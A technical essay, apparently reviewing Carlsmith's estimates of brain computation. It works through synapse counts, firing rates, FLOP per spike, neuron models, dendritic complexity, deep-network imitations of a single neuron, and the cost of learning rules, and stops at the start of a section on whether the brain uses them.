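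These figures are for the cortex, and AI Impacts tried to extend them to the whole brain by assuming that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its firing rate. Taking the neocortex to be 80% of the brain's volume and 44% of its energy use, it got a whole-brain average of 0.29 spikes per second, or 1.82 if cortical neurons fire once per second. But the two percentages assume different cortex sizes. The 44% is Lennie's estimate, which takes the cortex to be only about 37% of the brain by weight, while the 80% comes from a different measurement that found about twice the cortical volume. Using 37% in the same formula lowers the 0.29 to 0.13. The formula is also rough, because much of the brain's energy use doesn't depend on spikes. The extension therefore gives little reason to expect a higher or lower firing rate outside the cortex.

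AI Impacts estimates that neurons average 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and Carlsmith estimates 0.1 to 1, though he considers 10 possible. Some older estimates used 100. A busy neuron can plausibly fire that fast for a short period, as monkeys' neurons can during a task, but by Lennie's calculation an average of 100 would raise the cortex's energy use to 79 times normal, about seven times what the entire body uses. Lennie also found that if a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for only about one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment.

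The best evidence for a higher average comes from the visual cortex, whose glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that this increase could supply the energy for 0.8 spikes per second if the neurons were otherwise silent. If they were already firing 3 times per second, as recordings from anaesthetised macaques suggest, it could raise their rate to 5. But those recordings probably overrepresent active cells, and sensory cortex seems to be among the most energy-intensive parts of the cortex.

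### What each arriving spike requires

The simplest model, which Amodei suggested to Carlsmith, treats each spike across a synapse as a single addition of the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks usually need two operations per connection, because they multiply the input by a weight before adding it. But a spike either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply. The inputs in an artificial network are also more like firing rates, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. The comparison therefore suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike.

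The numbers in these calculations don't have to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths. They counted two strengths as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell whether a signal was above or below a threshold 69% of the time. Some other estimates are one bit or less, and some experiments suggest that certain synapses have only two strengths. For a neuron's voltage, Christof Koch suggested 6 to 7 bits. Ordinary floating point numbers use 32 bits, but Carlsmith guesses 8 would be enough.

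Lower precision reduces the work in each operation but not the number of operations a simulation needs. If precision is too low, rounding can also erase small inputs, a limit that measurements of synapses don't capture. For example, if a computer stores voltages between −100 and 0 millivolts in 8 bits, the smallest step is about 0.4 millivolts. A spike with a weight of 0.1 millivolts then leaves the stored voltage unchanged, however many such spikes arrive one after another. A simulation might need to store the voltage at higher precision than the weights, or round it randomly so that small additions count on average.

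Real synapses are also unreliable. When a spike arrives, the chance that a release site lets out neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%, depending on the synapse. Lennie assumed that half of spikes fail to trigger a response, though fewer than 20% fail near body temperature when spikes are infrequent. Human synapses may be more reliable than those of other species. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes studies that found large release areas and large stores of neurotransmitter in them.

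Simulating random release takes little extra computation if the chance of release is fixed. The computer draws a random number, compares it with that chance, and adds the weight only if the release succeeds. Christiano thought that sampling from an approximation of the real distribution would also take little computation. Many models leave the randomness out. This would be safe if synapses are unreliable mainly because reliability takes a lot of energy, which is Carlsmith's guess. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* gives that idea some support from a network trained to recognise objects in images. But its title also mentions another possible benefit, helping a network learn new things without losing old ones. If brains use the randomness that way, a model without it might miss that benefit. De Schutter thought it an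 open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complex ways that would take more computation to reproduce.

The chance of release depends on how recently the synapse was active, which complicates the estimate. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, raised this in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019). A model can account for this dependence by storing one or two extra numbers per synapse and updating them when a spike arrives. Pearlmutter wasn't sure how many FLOP this would add, but thought it might not be many because a synapse probably stores very little information.

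The effect of a spike on the receiving neuron's voltage also rises and fades over time, because the neuron's channels close again over several milliseconds or longer. Two spikes a few milliseconds apart may together trigger a new spike when neither would alone, and Marblestone warned that a model that ignores this rise and fall will get the wrong output. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits based on biology, gave 40 FLOP per spike as a lower bound for the response over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but one possible reading is 20 steps of 1 millisecond at two FLOP each.

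The 40 FLOP may be avoidable. If the effects of all of a neuron's synapses decay exponentially at the same rate, their sum decays at that rate too, so the computer can add each arriving weight to a single running total and shrink the total once per time step. This takes one addition per spike, plus a small amount of computation per neuron. A neuron with a few types of synapse needs a few totals. The shortcut fails if a synapse's response depends on the voltage at its place on the dendrite, as it does for NMDA receptors, but the extra computation then belongs largely to the model of the neuron. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, Marblestone and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, thought a model could probably summarise the time course fairly easily or leave it out.

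Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for complications such as elaborate control of random release. Pearlmutter called 100 full-precision FLOP "pretty pessimistic" and thought that 1 to 100 low-precision FLOP "sounds about right". But neither derived the figure from a complete account of what a synapse does. Synapses contain intricate molecular machinery that researchers don't fully understand, and some of it could affect transmission. The 100 is a generous allowance for the known effects, but someone who expects important unknown ones has no particular reason to treat it as an upper limit.

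### A worked example

Suppose a brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, its neurons fire on average once every two seconds, and each arriving spike takes 10 FLOP:

> 2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.5 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 10^15 FLOP/s

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two as they are.

| Input changed | Spikes through synapses per second | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^14 | 10^15 |
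| 10^14 synapses | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 0.16 spikes per second | 3.2 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| 1 spike per second | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 100 spikes per second | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 1 FLOP per spike | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10^14 | 10^16 |

Leaving aside the firing rate of 100 Hz, which the energy argument rules out, the biggest differences between estimates come from the FLOP per spike. This input also has the least direct evidence. Researchers can count synapses and measure glucose use, but no experiment measures how many FLOP a synapse needs.

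The inputs are not independent, either, because spikes use most of their energy at synapses, so a brain with more synapses per neuron can sustain fewer spikes. Carlsmith mentions in a note that the brain's limited energy might rule out some combinations, and we can check this with Lennie's figures. The top of Carlsmith's range for arrivals, 10^15 per second, combines 10^15 synapses with one spike per second. At about 1.4 × 10^5 ATP per arrival, this would use slightly more energy than the whole brain has. The worked example's 10^14 arrivals per second would use about a tenth of the brain's energy.

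This makes the top of the range for synaptic transmission, 10^17 FLOP/s, hard to reach with 100 FLOP per spike. Reaching it would require spikes that use much less energy than Lennie estimated, or several hundred FLOP per spike. The energy figures are uncertain enough that a few times 10^14 arrivals per second is still possible, which at 100 FLOP each gives a few times 10^16 FLOP/s.

### Synapses without spikes

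All of this assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of 1 millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. At 10 FLOP per update, the total in the worked example would rise from 10^15 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Shorter steps would raise it further. The choice between the two methods therefore affects the estimate more than any plausible disagreement about the number of synapses or the firing rate.

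Event-based counting is justified if nothing at the synapse changes between spikes, as in a model with a fixed weight. It can also work if the changes are predictable. For example, if the chance of release recovers exponentially after each spike, the computer can calculate the current value from the elapsed time only when the next spike arrives. A 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived.

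Updating a synapse at every time step makes sense when it responds continuously to things other than the spikes it receives, such as local voltage or calcium concentration. Those influences aren't known in advance, so the computer can't skip the steps between spikes. Synapses respond this way in some models of how they change during learning. For transmission alone, with the weight held fixed, Carlsmith has good reason to count only spike arrivals, though he allows that this could be wrong by a few orders of magnitude. People often use time steps because they are a convenient default, which isn't evidence that the brain's tasks require them.

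Hardware doesn't always benefit from the difference. Software for artificial neural networks usually stores connections in large tables and multiplies every entry by its input, even when the input is zero. At 0.5 spikes per second and 1 millisecond steps, only one synapse in 2,000 receives a spike in a given step, so a machine that worked this way would do about 2,000 multiplications for each useful one. Carlsmith quotes a white paper from the chip maker Cerebras that describes multiplying by zero as a waste of silicon, power and time. Some newer chips skip the zeros.

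An event-based simulation does far fewer additions than one that processes dense tables, but it must find the weights that each spike needs, and these may be scattered across memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much energy. The simulation may spend most of its time and energy fetching weights. Processors are fast at dense tables partly because they can fetch neighbouring numbers together and reuse them.

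## The cost of a neuron's decision to fire

Working out when each neuron fires could take more computation than synaptic transmission, although Carlsmith reports that Pearlmutter expected it to be "in the noise" by comparison. A brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but the estimate for transmission counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less. A neuron's voltage changes continuously, and most simulations recalculate it every millisecond or more often. At 1,000 steps per second, 10^11 neurons require 10^14 updates per second, which equals the number of spike arrivals per second in the worked example for synapses. Firing decisions then require more computation than transmission if updating a neuron takes more FLOP than processing an arriving spike.

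### What neuron models compute

The simplest firing rule compares the sum of a neuron's recent inputs with a threshold. If this comparison takes one FLOP and a computer makes it every 10 milliseconds for each neuron, 10^11 neurons require 10^13 FLOP/s. The transmission estimate already covers adding up the inputs. Most neuroscientists use models that also track the voltage between inputs, which takes more arithmetic. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond with each of eleven such models.

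The leaky integrate-and-fire model has a single variable, the voltage V above its resting level:

> τ dV/dt = RI − V

Here I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage V leaks away. At each time step, the computer calculates how fast V is changing, multiplies that by the length of the step, and adds the result to V. When V reaches the threshold, the computer records a spike and resets V. Izhikevich counted four operations and a comparison for each 1-millisecond step.

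He nevertheless called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations", because real neurons do many things that it can't. Some fire in bursts, many slow down when the input stays constant, and some fire just after an inhibitory input ends. Izhikevich listed 20 such features and proposed a model with two variables that can reproduce all of them:

> dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I
>
> du/dt = a(bV − u)

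The squared term makes the voltage V rise sharply once it is high enough, and the recovery variable u pulls it back down. When V reaches 30 millivolts, the computer resets it to a value c and increases u by d. Changing a, b, c and d produces the different firing patterns. Simulating the neuron this way takes 13 FLOP per millisecond.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's older model calculates the currents that produce the spike:

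> C dV/dt = −g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_L(V − E_L) + I

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three terms with a g are currents of potassium, sodium and other ions, each driven by the difference between the voltage and that ion's equilibrium voltage E. The variables n, m and h describe how far the channels are open, and each has its own equation, with exponentials that depend on the voltage. The equations produce the spike without a reset, but the time steps must be short enough to follow its shape. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOP per 0.1-millisecond step, allowing ten operations per exponential.

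| Model | Variables | Time step | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold comparison | None | 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 1 ms | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

### Solving the models accurately

Hodgkin-Huxley takes about 90 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model in this table, because it needs about nine times as much arithmetic per step and ten times as many steps. Izhikevich chose the step lengths, aiming for reasonable accuracy, so the comparison depends on whether 1 millisecond is short enough for his model. In 2014, Skocik and Long used three standard numerical methods to work out the time steps each model needs for an accurate solution, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*. The leaky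 integrate-and-fire model still took the least computation, but Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin-Huxley took comparable amounts.

The reset is a large part of the problem. The voltage in Izhikevich's model rises steeply at the end of a spike, so a simulation with long steps resets it at slightly the wrong moment. The reset also changes u, which carries the error into later spikes. Hodgkin-Huxley has no reset, so it avoids this error. *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2017) tested steps from 0.0001 to 1 millisecond and measured processor time instead of FLOP. The processor time for Izhikevich's model was closer to Hodgkin-Huxley's than to the leaky integrate-and-fire model's, and Hodgkin-Huxley gave the best balance of accuracy and computation. The disagreement with Izhikevich is mostly about the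 number of steps, since *Evolving spiking neural networks* gives about 7 FLOP per step for leaky integrate-and-fire and 16 for Izhikevich's model, close to his original counts.

The recounts are consistent with a range of totals for the brain. For 10^11 neurons, Izhikevich's model would require 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s with steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 1.3 × 10^17 with steps of 0.01 milliseconds. The Hodgkin-Huxley model can also be run with less computation. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested storing the values of the exponential functions in tables, and *Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (2021) reports that better numerical methods made networks of these neurons run up to 8 or 10 times faster. A tenfold reduction in Izhikevich's count for Hodgkin-Huxley would bring the total to about 10^16 FLOP/s.

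The recounts give less reason to raise the estimate than they seem to. They count a simulation as accurate if it is close to the exact solution of the model's own equations, but a brain simulation only needs the model to behave like a neuron. If Izhikevich's model fits real neurons well with 1-millisecond steps, it doesn't matter that shorter steps would change its behaviour. The tests also used constant currents that made the neurons fire 70, 90 or 120 times per second, so timing errors built up over many spikes. Real neurons fire far less often on average. The figure of 10^15 for Izhikevich's model is still reasonable, although the recounts undermine the common view that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons require far too much computation for large simulations.

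A simulation can also save work while a neuron is quiet. *NeuroML-DB* describes a simulator that adjusts its steps to keep the error constant, and takes roughly a fixed number of steps per second plus some extra steps for each spike. *The silence of the neurons* proposes a way to skip some of the arithmetic in Izhikevich's model. *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques Using Parallel CPU-GPU Co-processing for Spiking Neural Networks* discusses event-driven methods, which calculate a neuron's behaviour in advance and store it in tables.

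Updating neurons only when a spike arrives yields limited savings because neurons receive spikes much more often than they send them. In the worked example, 10^14 spikes arrive per second at 10^11 neurons, so the average neuron receives one every millisecond and would need about as many updates as it would with 1-millisecond steps.

### How well simple models predict spikes

Experimenters can control the light entering the retina and record the spikes of its ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain. A common model multiplies recent light levels by fixed weights, adds the results, and uses a curve to turn the sum into a firing rate. Keat and colleagues (2001) tested a model of this type on salamander, rabbit and cat cells, using random flicker. The simulated spikes matched the real ones about as closely as real responses to repeats of the same flicker matched each other. In a 2016 talk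 that Carlsmith cites, Meister reported an 80% correlation between a similar model and real responses to a naturalistic film. The real responses correlated with one another at about 85 to 90%.

Experimenters usually inject a fluctuating current into the cell body of a cortical neuron in a dish. Gerstner and Naud (2009) reported that an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex, and 81.6% of the spikes of an interneuron, which acts mostly on its neighbours. A later review by the same researchers gave 60 to 82% for pyramidal cells and 60 to 100% for fast-spiking interneurons, counting only the spikes that were predictable given the cells' own variability.

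These results are good for such simple models, but current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where most inputs arrive. Naud and colleagues (2014) also injected current into a pyramidal cell's main dendrite. The spikes of their two-compartment model coincided with 50% of the real ones, or 72% after allowing for the cell's variability. The adjusted figure is close to the best result for the cell body alone, 76%. But two injection sites are a crude substitute for thousands of synapses. De Schutter told Carlsmith that researchers have no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specific pattern of synaptic input. Some effects in dendrites occur mainly when neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time, so they would not show up in an experiment without such patterns.

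It is also unclear what to measure when judging a neuron model. If only firing rates matter to the brain's tasks, a model can get the timing of individual spikes wrong and still be adequate. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all. Barn owls, for example, use very precise spike timing to locate sounds.

A more direct test is whether a simple model can reproduce what a circuit does. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals produce rhythms that control muscles, and single-compartment models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type reproduce these rhythms. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit and found that very different settings produced similar rhythms, so at least this output doesn't require exact copies of the neurons. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details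 help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do. So a model that reproduces the rhythm may still fail when the animal has to do something slightly different.

Doing a neuron's calculation directly, instead of simulating its biophysics, might also reduce the computation needed. For example, researchers think that the biophysics of the dendrites and cell body of a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions carries out a calculation involving logarithms, addition and multiplication, which a computer could do directly. This approach works only when researchers know what a neuron does, and for most neurons they don't.

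### Computation in dendrites

Dendrites process inputs as well as carrying them to the cell body. The combined effect of two inputs on the same branch can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Voltage-sensitive channels can produce spikes within the dendrites, and some spikes from the cell body travel back into them. If one of these returning spikes coincides with certain inputs to the dendrites, the neuron may fire a burst. In recordings from living animals, Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendritic spikes were five times as frequent as spikes at the cell body during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as frequent during exploration. Such frequent spikes would use a lot of energy, which suggests that they do something useful, but it is uncertain how much the brain's tasks depend on them.

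A compartmental model of the brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s under Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions, because it divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments that each need roughly as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Much simpler models may be enough. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a two-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, and it explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected a few extra compartments or subunits to be adequate, and the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled an estimate of about five.

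Amodei suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. In many models, a dendritic branch adds up some of the neuron's inputs and applies a nonlinearity, which is a function that makes the output out of proportion to the input. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each nonlinearity takes 10. A point neuron model adds all the inputs together and applies one nonlinearity. A model with ten dendritic subunits applies a nonlinearity to each group of 100 inputs, adds the ten results, and applies a final nonlinearity:

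> Point neuron model: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
>
> Ten subunits: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The dendrites add only 11%. Because they form a branching tree, the number of nonlinearities can't exceed the number of inputs. Even with 1,000 subunits, the total would be about 12,000 FLOP, roughly 12 times the point neuron model's. The argument assumes that each nonlinearity takes little computation and that signals flow towards the cell body. Spikes that travel back into the dendrites complicate that second assumption, though the tree still limits communication between branches. Various experts found the argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

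The argument also compares the dendrites with a model that processes all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas event-based counting includes an input only when it receives a spike. If each input receives one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives each millisecond, so the synapses require one FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,000. The nonlinearities still take the same amount of computation if the computer recalculates them every millisecond.

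| Subunits | FLOP per step, all inputs counted | FLOP per step, arriving spikes only | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, arriving spikes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,010 | 11 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

With event-based counting, ten subunits multiply the computation by 11 instead of adding 11%. The tree argument is therefore not a good reason to ignore dendrites in an estimate like Carlsmith's.

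The table's figures may still be too high. Some nonlinearities need fewer than ten FLOP, such as one that only replaces negative numbers with zero. At one FLOP per nonlinearity, the model with ten subunits would need 22 FLOP per step. A computer might also recalculate only the subunit that has just received a spike. This would introduce some error, because the voltage in the other subunits decays between spikes, which changes their outputs.

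### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The best-known evidence that dendrites require much more computation comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They simulated a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex with a detailed compartmental model, gave it random synaptic inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes in each millisecond. They used the size of the smallest network that succeeded as a measure of the cell's complexity.

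In a check of the method, a network with a single hidden unit predicted an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses well. The pyramidal cell was much harder to predict. Fully connected networks failed, even when they were deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels worked. This kind of network applies learned filters to a window of recent inputs.

This network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its score for spikes was 0.9911, meaning that it rated a millisecond with a spike above a millisecond without one 99.11% of the time. Spikes are rare, so even a low rate of false predictions can add many false spikes relative to real ones. A network that wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds without one, the rate Beniaguev and colleagues chose for the integrate-and-fire neuron, produces about two false spikes per second. Some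 of these may be real spikes predicted slightly too early or late.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses that respond to voltage as well as to neurotransmitter. The current through them therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed this voltage dependence, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

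Carlsmith estimated how much computation the seven-layer network requires. The first layer has 1,278 inputs, and he assumed filters 35 milliseconds long, which gives 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond. The other six layers need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. The paper's lead author told him that the per-neuron figure looked about right.

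ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, summarises the result as 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" for one real neuron. That number is a poor guide to the computation involved, because each unit in the network receives thousands of weighted inputs every millisecond, so 900 units require far more computation than 900 Izhikevich neurons.

Carlsmith found the result interesting but did not treat it as strong evidence. It came from a single study that was unpublished at the time but has since appeared in *Neuron*, and Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might work. Event-based counting would also remove most of the first layer's arithmetic, because nearly all inputs in a given millisecond are zero.

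The network may not do less arithmetic than the compartmental model it replaces. Beniaguev and colleagues report that it runs several orders of magnitude faster, but processors are very fast at the large, regular calculations such networks use. The compartmental model solves thousands of equations, and Izhikevich's count for the Hodgkin-Huxley model implies about 300 FLOP per equation per millisecond. At that rate, 10,000 equations would require 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, several times less than the network. Shorter time steps would raise the compartmental model's count and could close this gap. Either way, the network's size is weak evidence about how much computation the cell requires.

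### A much smaller imitation

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) tried a model structured more like a neuron. It keeps a decaying trace of the input at each synapse and a set of memory units that fade at different rates. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the current memories to update the memories. The model then uses the memories to calculate the chance of a spike.

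On the same data, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron reached the standard of 0.991 for spikes with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A variant called Branch-ELM, which first adds up neighbouring inputs as a dendritic branch might, needed only about 8,000. The convolutional network was so large partly because it has no lasting internal state and must recompute the effect of past inputs at every step, whereas the ELM neuron stores that effect in its memories.

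The ELM neuron has 1,278 inputs, 20 memory units and 40 hidden units, which gives (1,278 + 20) × 40 + 40 × 20 = 52,720 connections, matching the reported number of parameters. Each connection requires one multiplication and one addition every millisecond. Including the updates to the traces, this is about 1.1 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^19 FLOP/s for the brain. The same calculation for Branch-ELM gives about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain.

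The ELM neuron needs even less computation if all its traces decay at the same rate, because the running-total shortcut for synapses then applies. The neuron keeps one total for each of its 40 hidden units, so each arriving spike requires 40 additions. If each input receives about one spike per second, the whole calculation takes roughly 4,000 FLOP per millisecond, mostly for the connections between the memories and the hidden units.

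| Imitation of the pyramidal cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron with running totals | 53,000 | 4 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^17 |

The estimate thus falls by a factor of about 5,000 for the same cell and the same standard of accuracy, so the 10^21 figure mostly reflected the choice of network. The estimate in the last row is only about three times Izhikevich's figure for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and a further search might reduce it again.

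However, the ELM results don't support the simplest neuron models. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, many more than the one or two variables in common point models. Removing the hidden layer, which allows inputs to interact, also made predictions much worse. Leaky integrate-and-fire models did worse than an ELM neuron with only a few memory units. If the brain's tasks depend on everything the compartmental model does, 10^15 FLOP/s is probably too low for firing decisions.

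### Whether neurons use this complexity

All these networks imitate another model, and researchers don't know how closely that model matches a living cell. Druckmann told Carlsmith that it isn't obvious that such compartmental models capture what a neuron does. An imitation can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. A network trained on random synaptic inputs might likewise do badly on the organised patterns a working brain produces.

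Random inputs could also make the neuron look more complicated than it needs to be. A network scores well only if it predicts the neuron's response to any combination of inputs, including many that may never occur in a brain. It must also reproduce the voltage and the timing of each spike, even if other neurons would respond the same way to a slightly different output.

Scaling up from this cell to the whole brain is also difficult because neurons differ in complexity. A layer 5 pyramidal cell is a large neuron with elaborate dendrites, and only about 19 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex by Lennie's figure. Smaller neurons with fewer inputs would presumably need less computation, but human pyramidal cells could be more complex than the rat cell in the study. Idan Segev, a co-author of the paper, told Medical Xpress (2021) that the method could compare mouse and human neurons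 by the number of layers needed to imitate them. The ELM results suggest that this measure would be unreliable, since the same cell needs seven layers in one type of network and a single hidden layer in another. The comparison would at least have to use the same type of network for both species and search for the smallest version that works.

Even a perfect imitation of a neuron would not show whether the brain uses the neuron's complexity. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, as Carlsmith notes, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Spieler and colleagues also found that ELM neurons with more memory units and longer timescales can solve difficult machine learning problems, such as tracing a path through an image presented as a sequence of 16,000 values. This is evidence that the design is powerful, but these versions were not fitted to a cell.

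As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a real pyramidal neuron on a task their network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought that success on a task believed to need a very large network would be very strong evidence against the simple models. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits.

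## The cost of learning and of slower signals

The figures for transmission and firing assume that synaptic weights are fixed and that neurons always respond in the same way. A simulation built on them might be able to tie a shoelace, but it could not learn a new knot. Many tasks require no learning while someone is doing them, and many end before the slower changes in a synapse could have any effect. Carlsmith still includes learning in his estimate, because the estimate has to cover everything a brain can do, and that includes learning new tasks.

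A pattern of firing in a network with fixed weights could hold a short-term memory, and the estimate already covers those spikes, so this kind of learning needs no extra computation. Other kinds of learning change the cells themselves. Synapses strengthen or weaken, for a few hundred milliseconds or much longer. Neurons change their firing thresholds and the ion channels in their membranes (intrinsic plasticity). The brain also grows new synapses and loses old ones. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how these changes produce learning, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation various candidate learning rules would require.

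### Learning rules

The oldest candidates are Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. The simplest is:

> Δw = η × x × y

Here Δw is the change in the synaptic weight w, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The rule takes two multiplications, plus an addition to update the weight, so it needs 3 FLOP. Left alone, it makes weights grow without limit, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse again. Oja's rule adds a term that holds the weight back:

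> Δw = η × y × (x − y × w)

Carlsmith gives a range of 3 to 5 FLOP per learning update, citing the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, who often uses a Hebbian rule with an added error signal in his large brain simulations. Zador expected the general outline of such rules to be correct.

In the version for individual spikes, as *The Computational Lens* (2023) describes it, a synapse strengthens more when the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one, and weakens when the receiving neuron fires first. A computer can simulate this by keeping a fading record of each neuron's recent spikes. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the computer lowers the weight based on the receiving neuron's record. When the receiving neuron fires, the computer raises the weights of all its incoming synapses based on the senders' records. Each change takes a multiplication and an addition. If both neurons fire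 at the same average rate, a synapse averages two changes per arriving spike, or 4 FLOP. The worked example for transmission had 10^14 arrivals per second, so this rule would add 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

Other learning rules add a third factor, such as dopamine. In an example from Marblestone, recorded in Open Philanthropy's notes, a synapse strengthens if both neurons were active and dopamine was present in the last three seconds or so. When a dopamine signal reaches every synapse at once, the computer doesn't have to update every weight immediately, because a weight has no effect on transmission until another spike arrives. It can keep one running record of dopamine for a whole region and apply it to each synapse when that spike comes. This takes only a handful of FLOP per arriving spike, provided that the synapse's own memory of recent activity fades in a predictable way.

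Gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, uses much more information. The computer measures how far a network's output is from the desired output, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation finds those directions by working backwards from the output. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) estimates that this takes about as much computation as one forward run of the network, because the computer calculates each neuron's error once and reuses it for all the weights leading into that neuron. By that estimate, learning roughly doubles the total computation.

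By a stricter count, learning triples the computation, because each connection needs a multiplication and an addition to run forward, another pair to pass the error back, and another pair to change the weight. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter's best guess was a factor of two, because algorithms known to work in large systems have roughly that overhead. He also mentioned a general technique for calculating gradients that multiplies the computation by at most six. If transmission requires 10^15 FLOP/s, learning would add between 10^15 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. These figures apply to one learning step per forward run, and fewer steps would add less.

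### Whether a brain could use them

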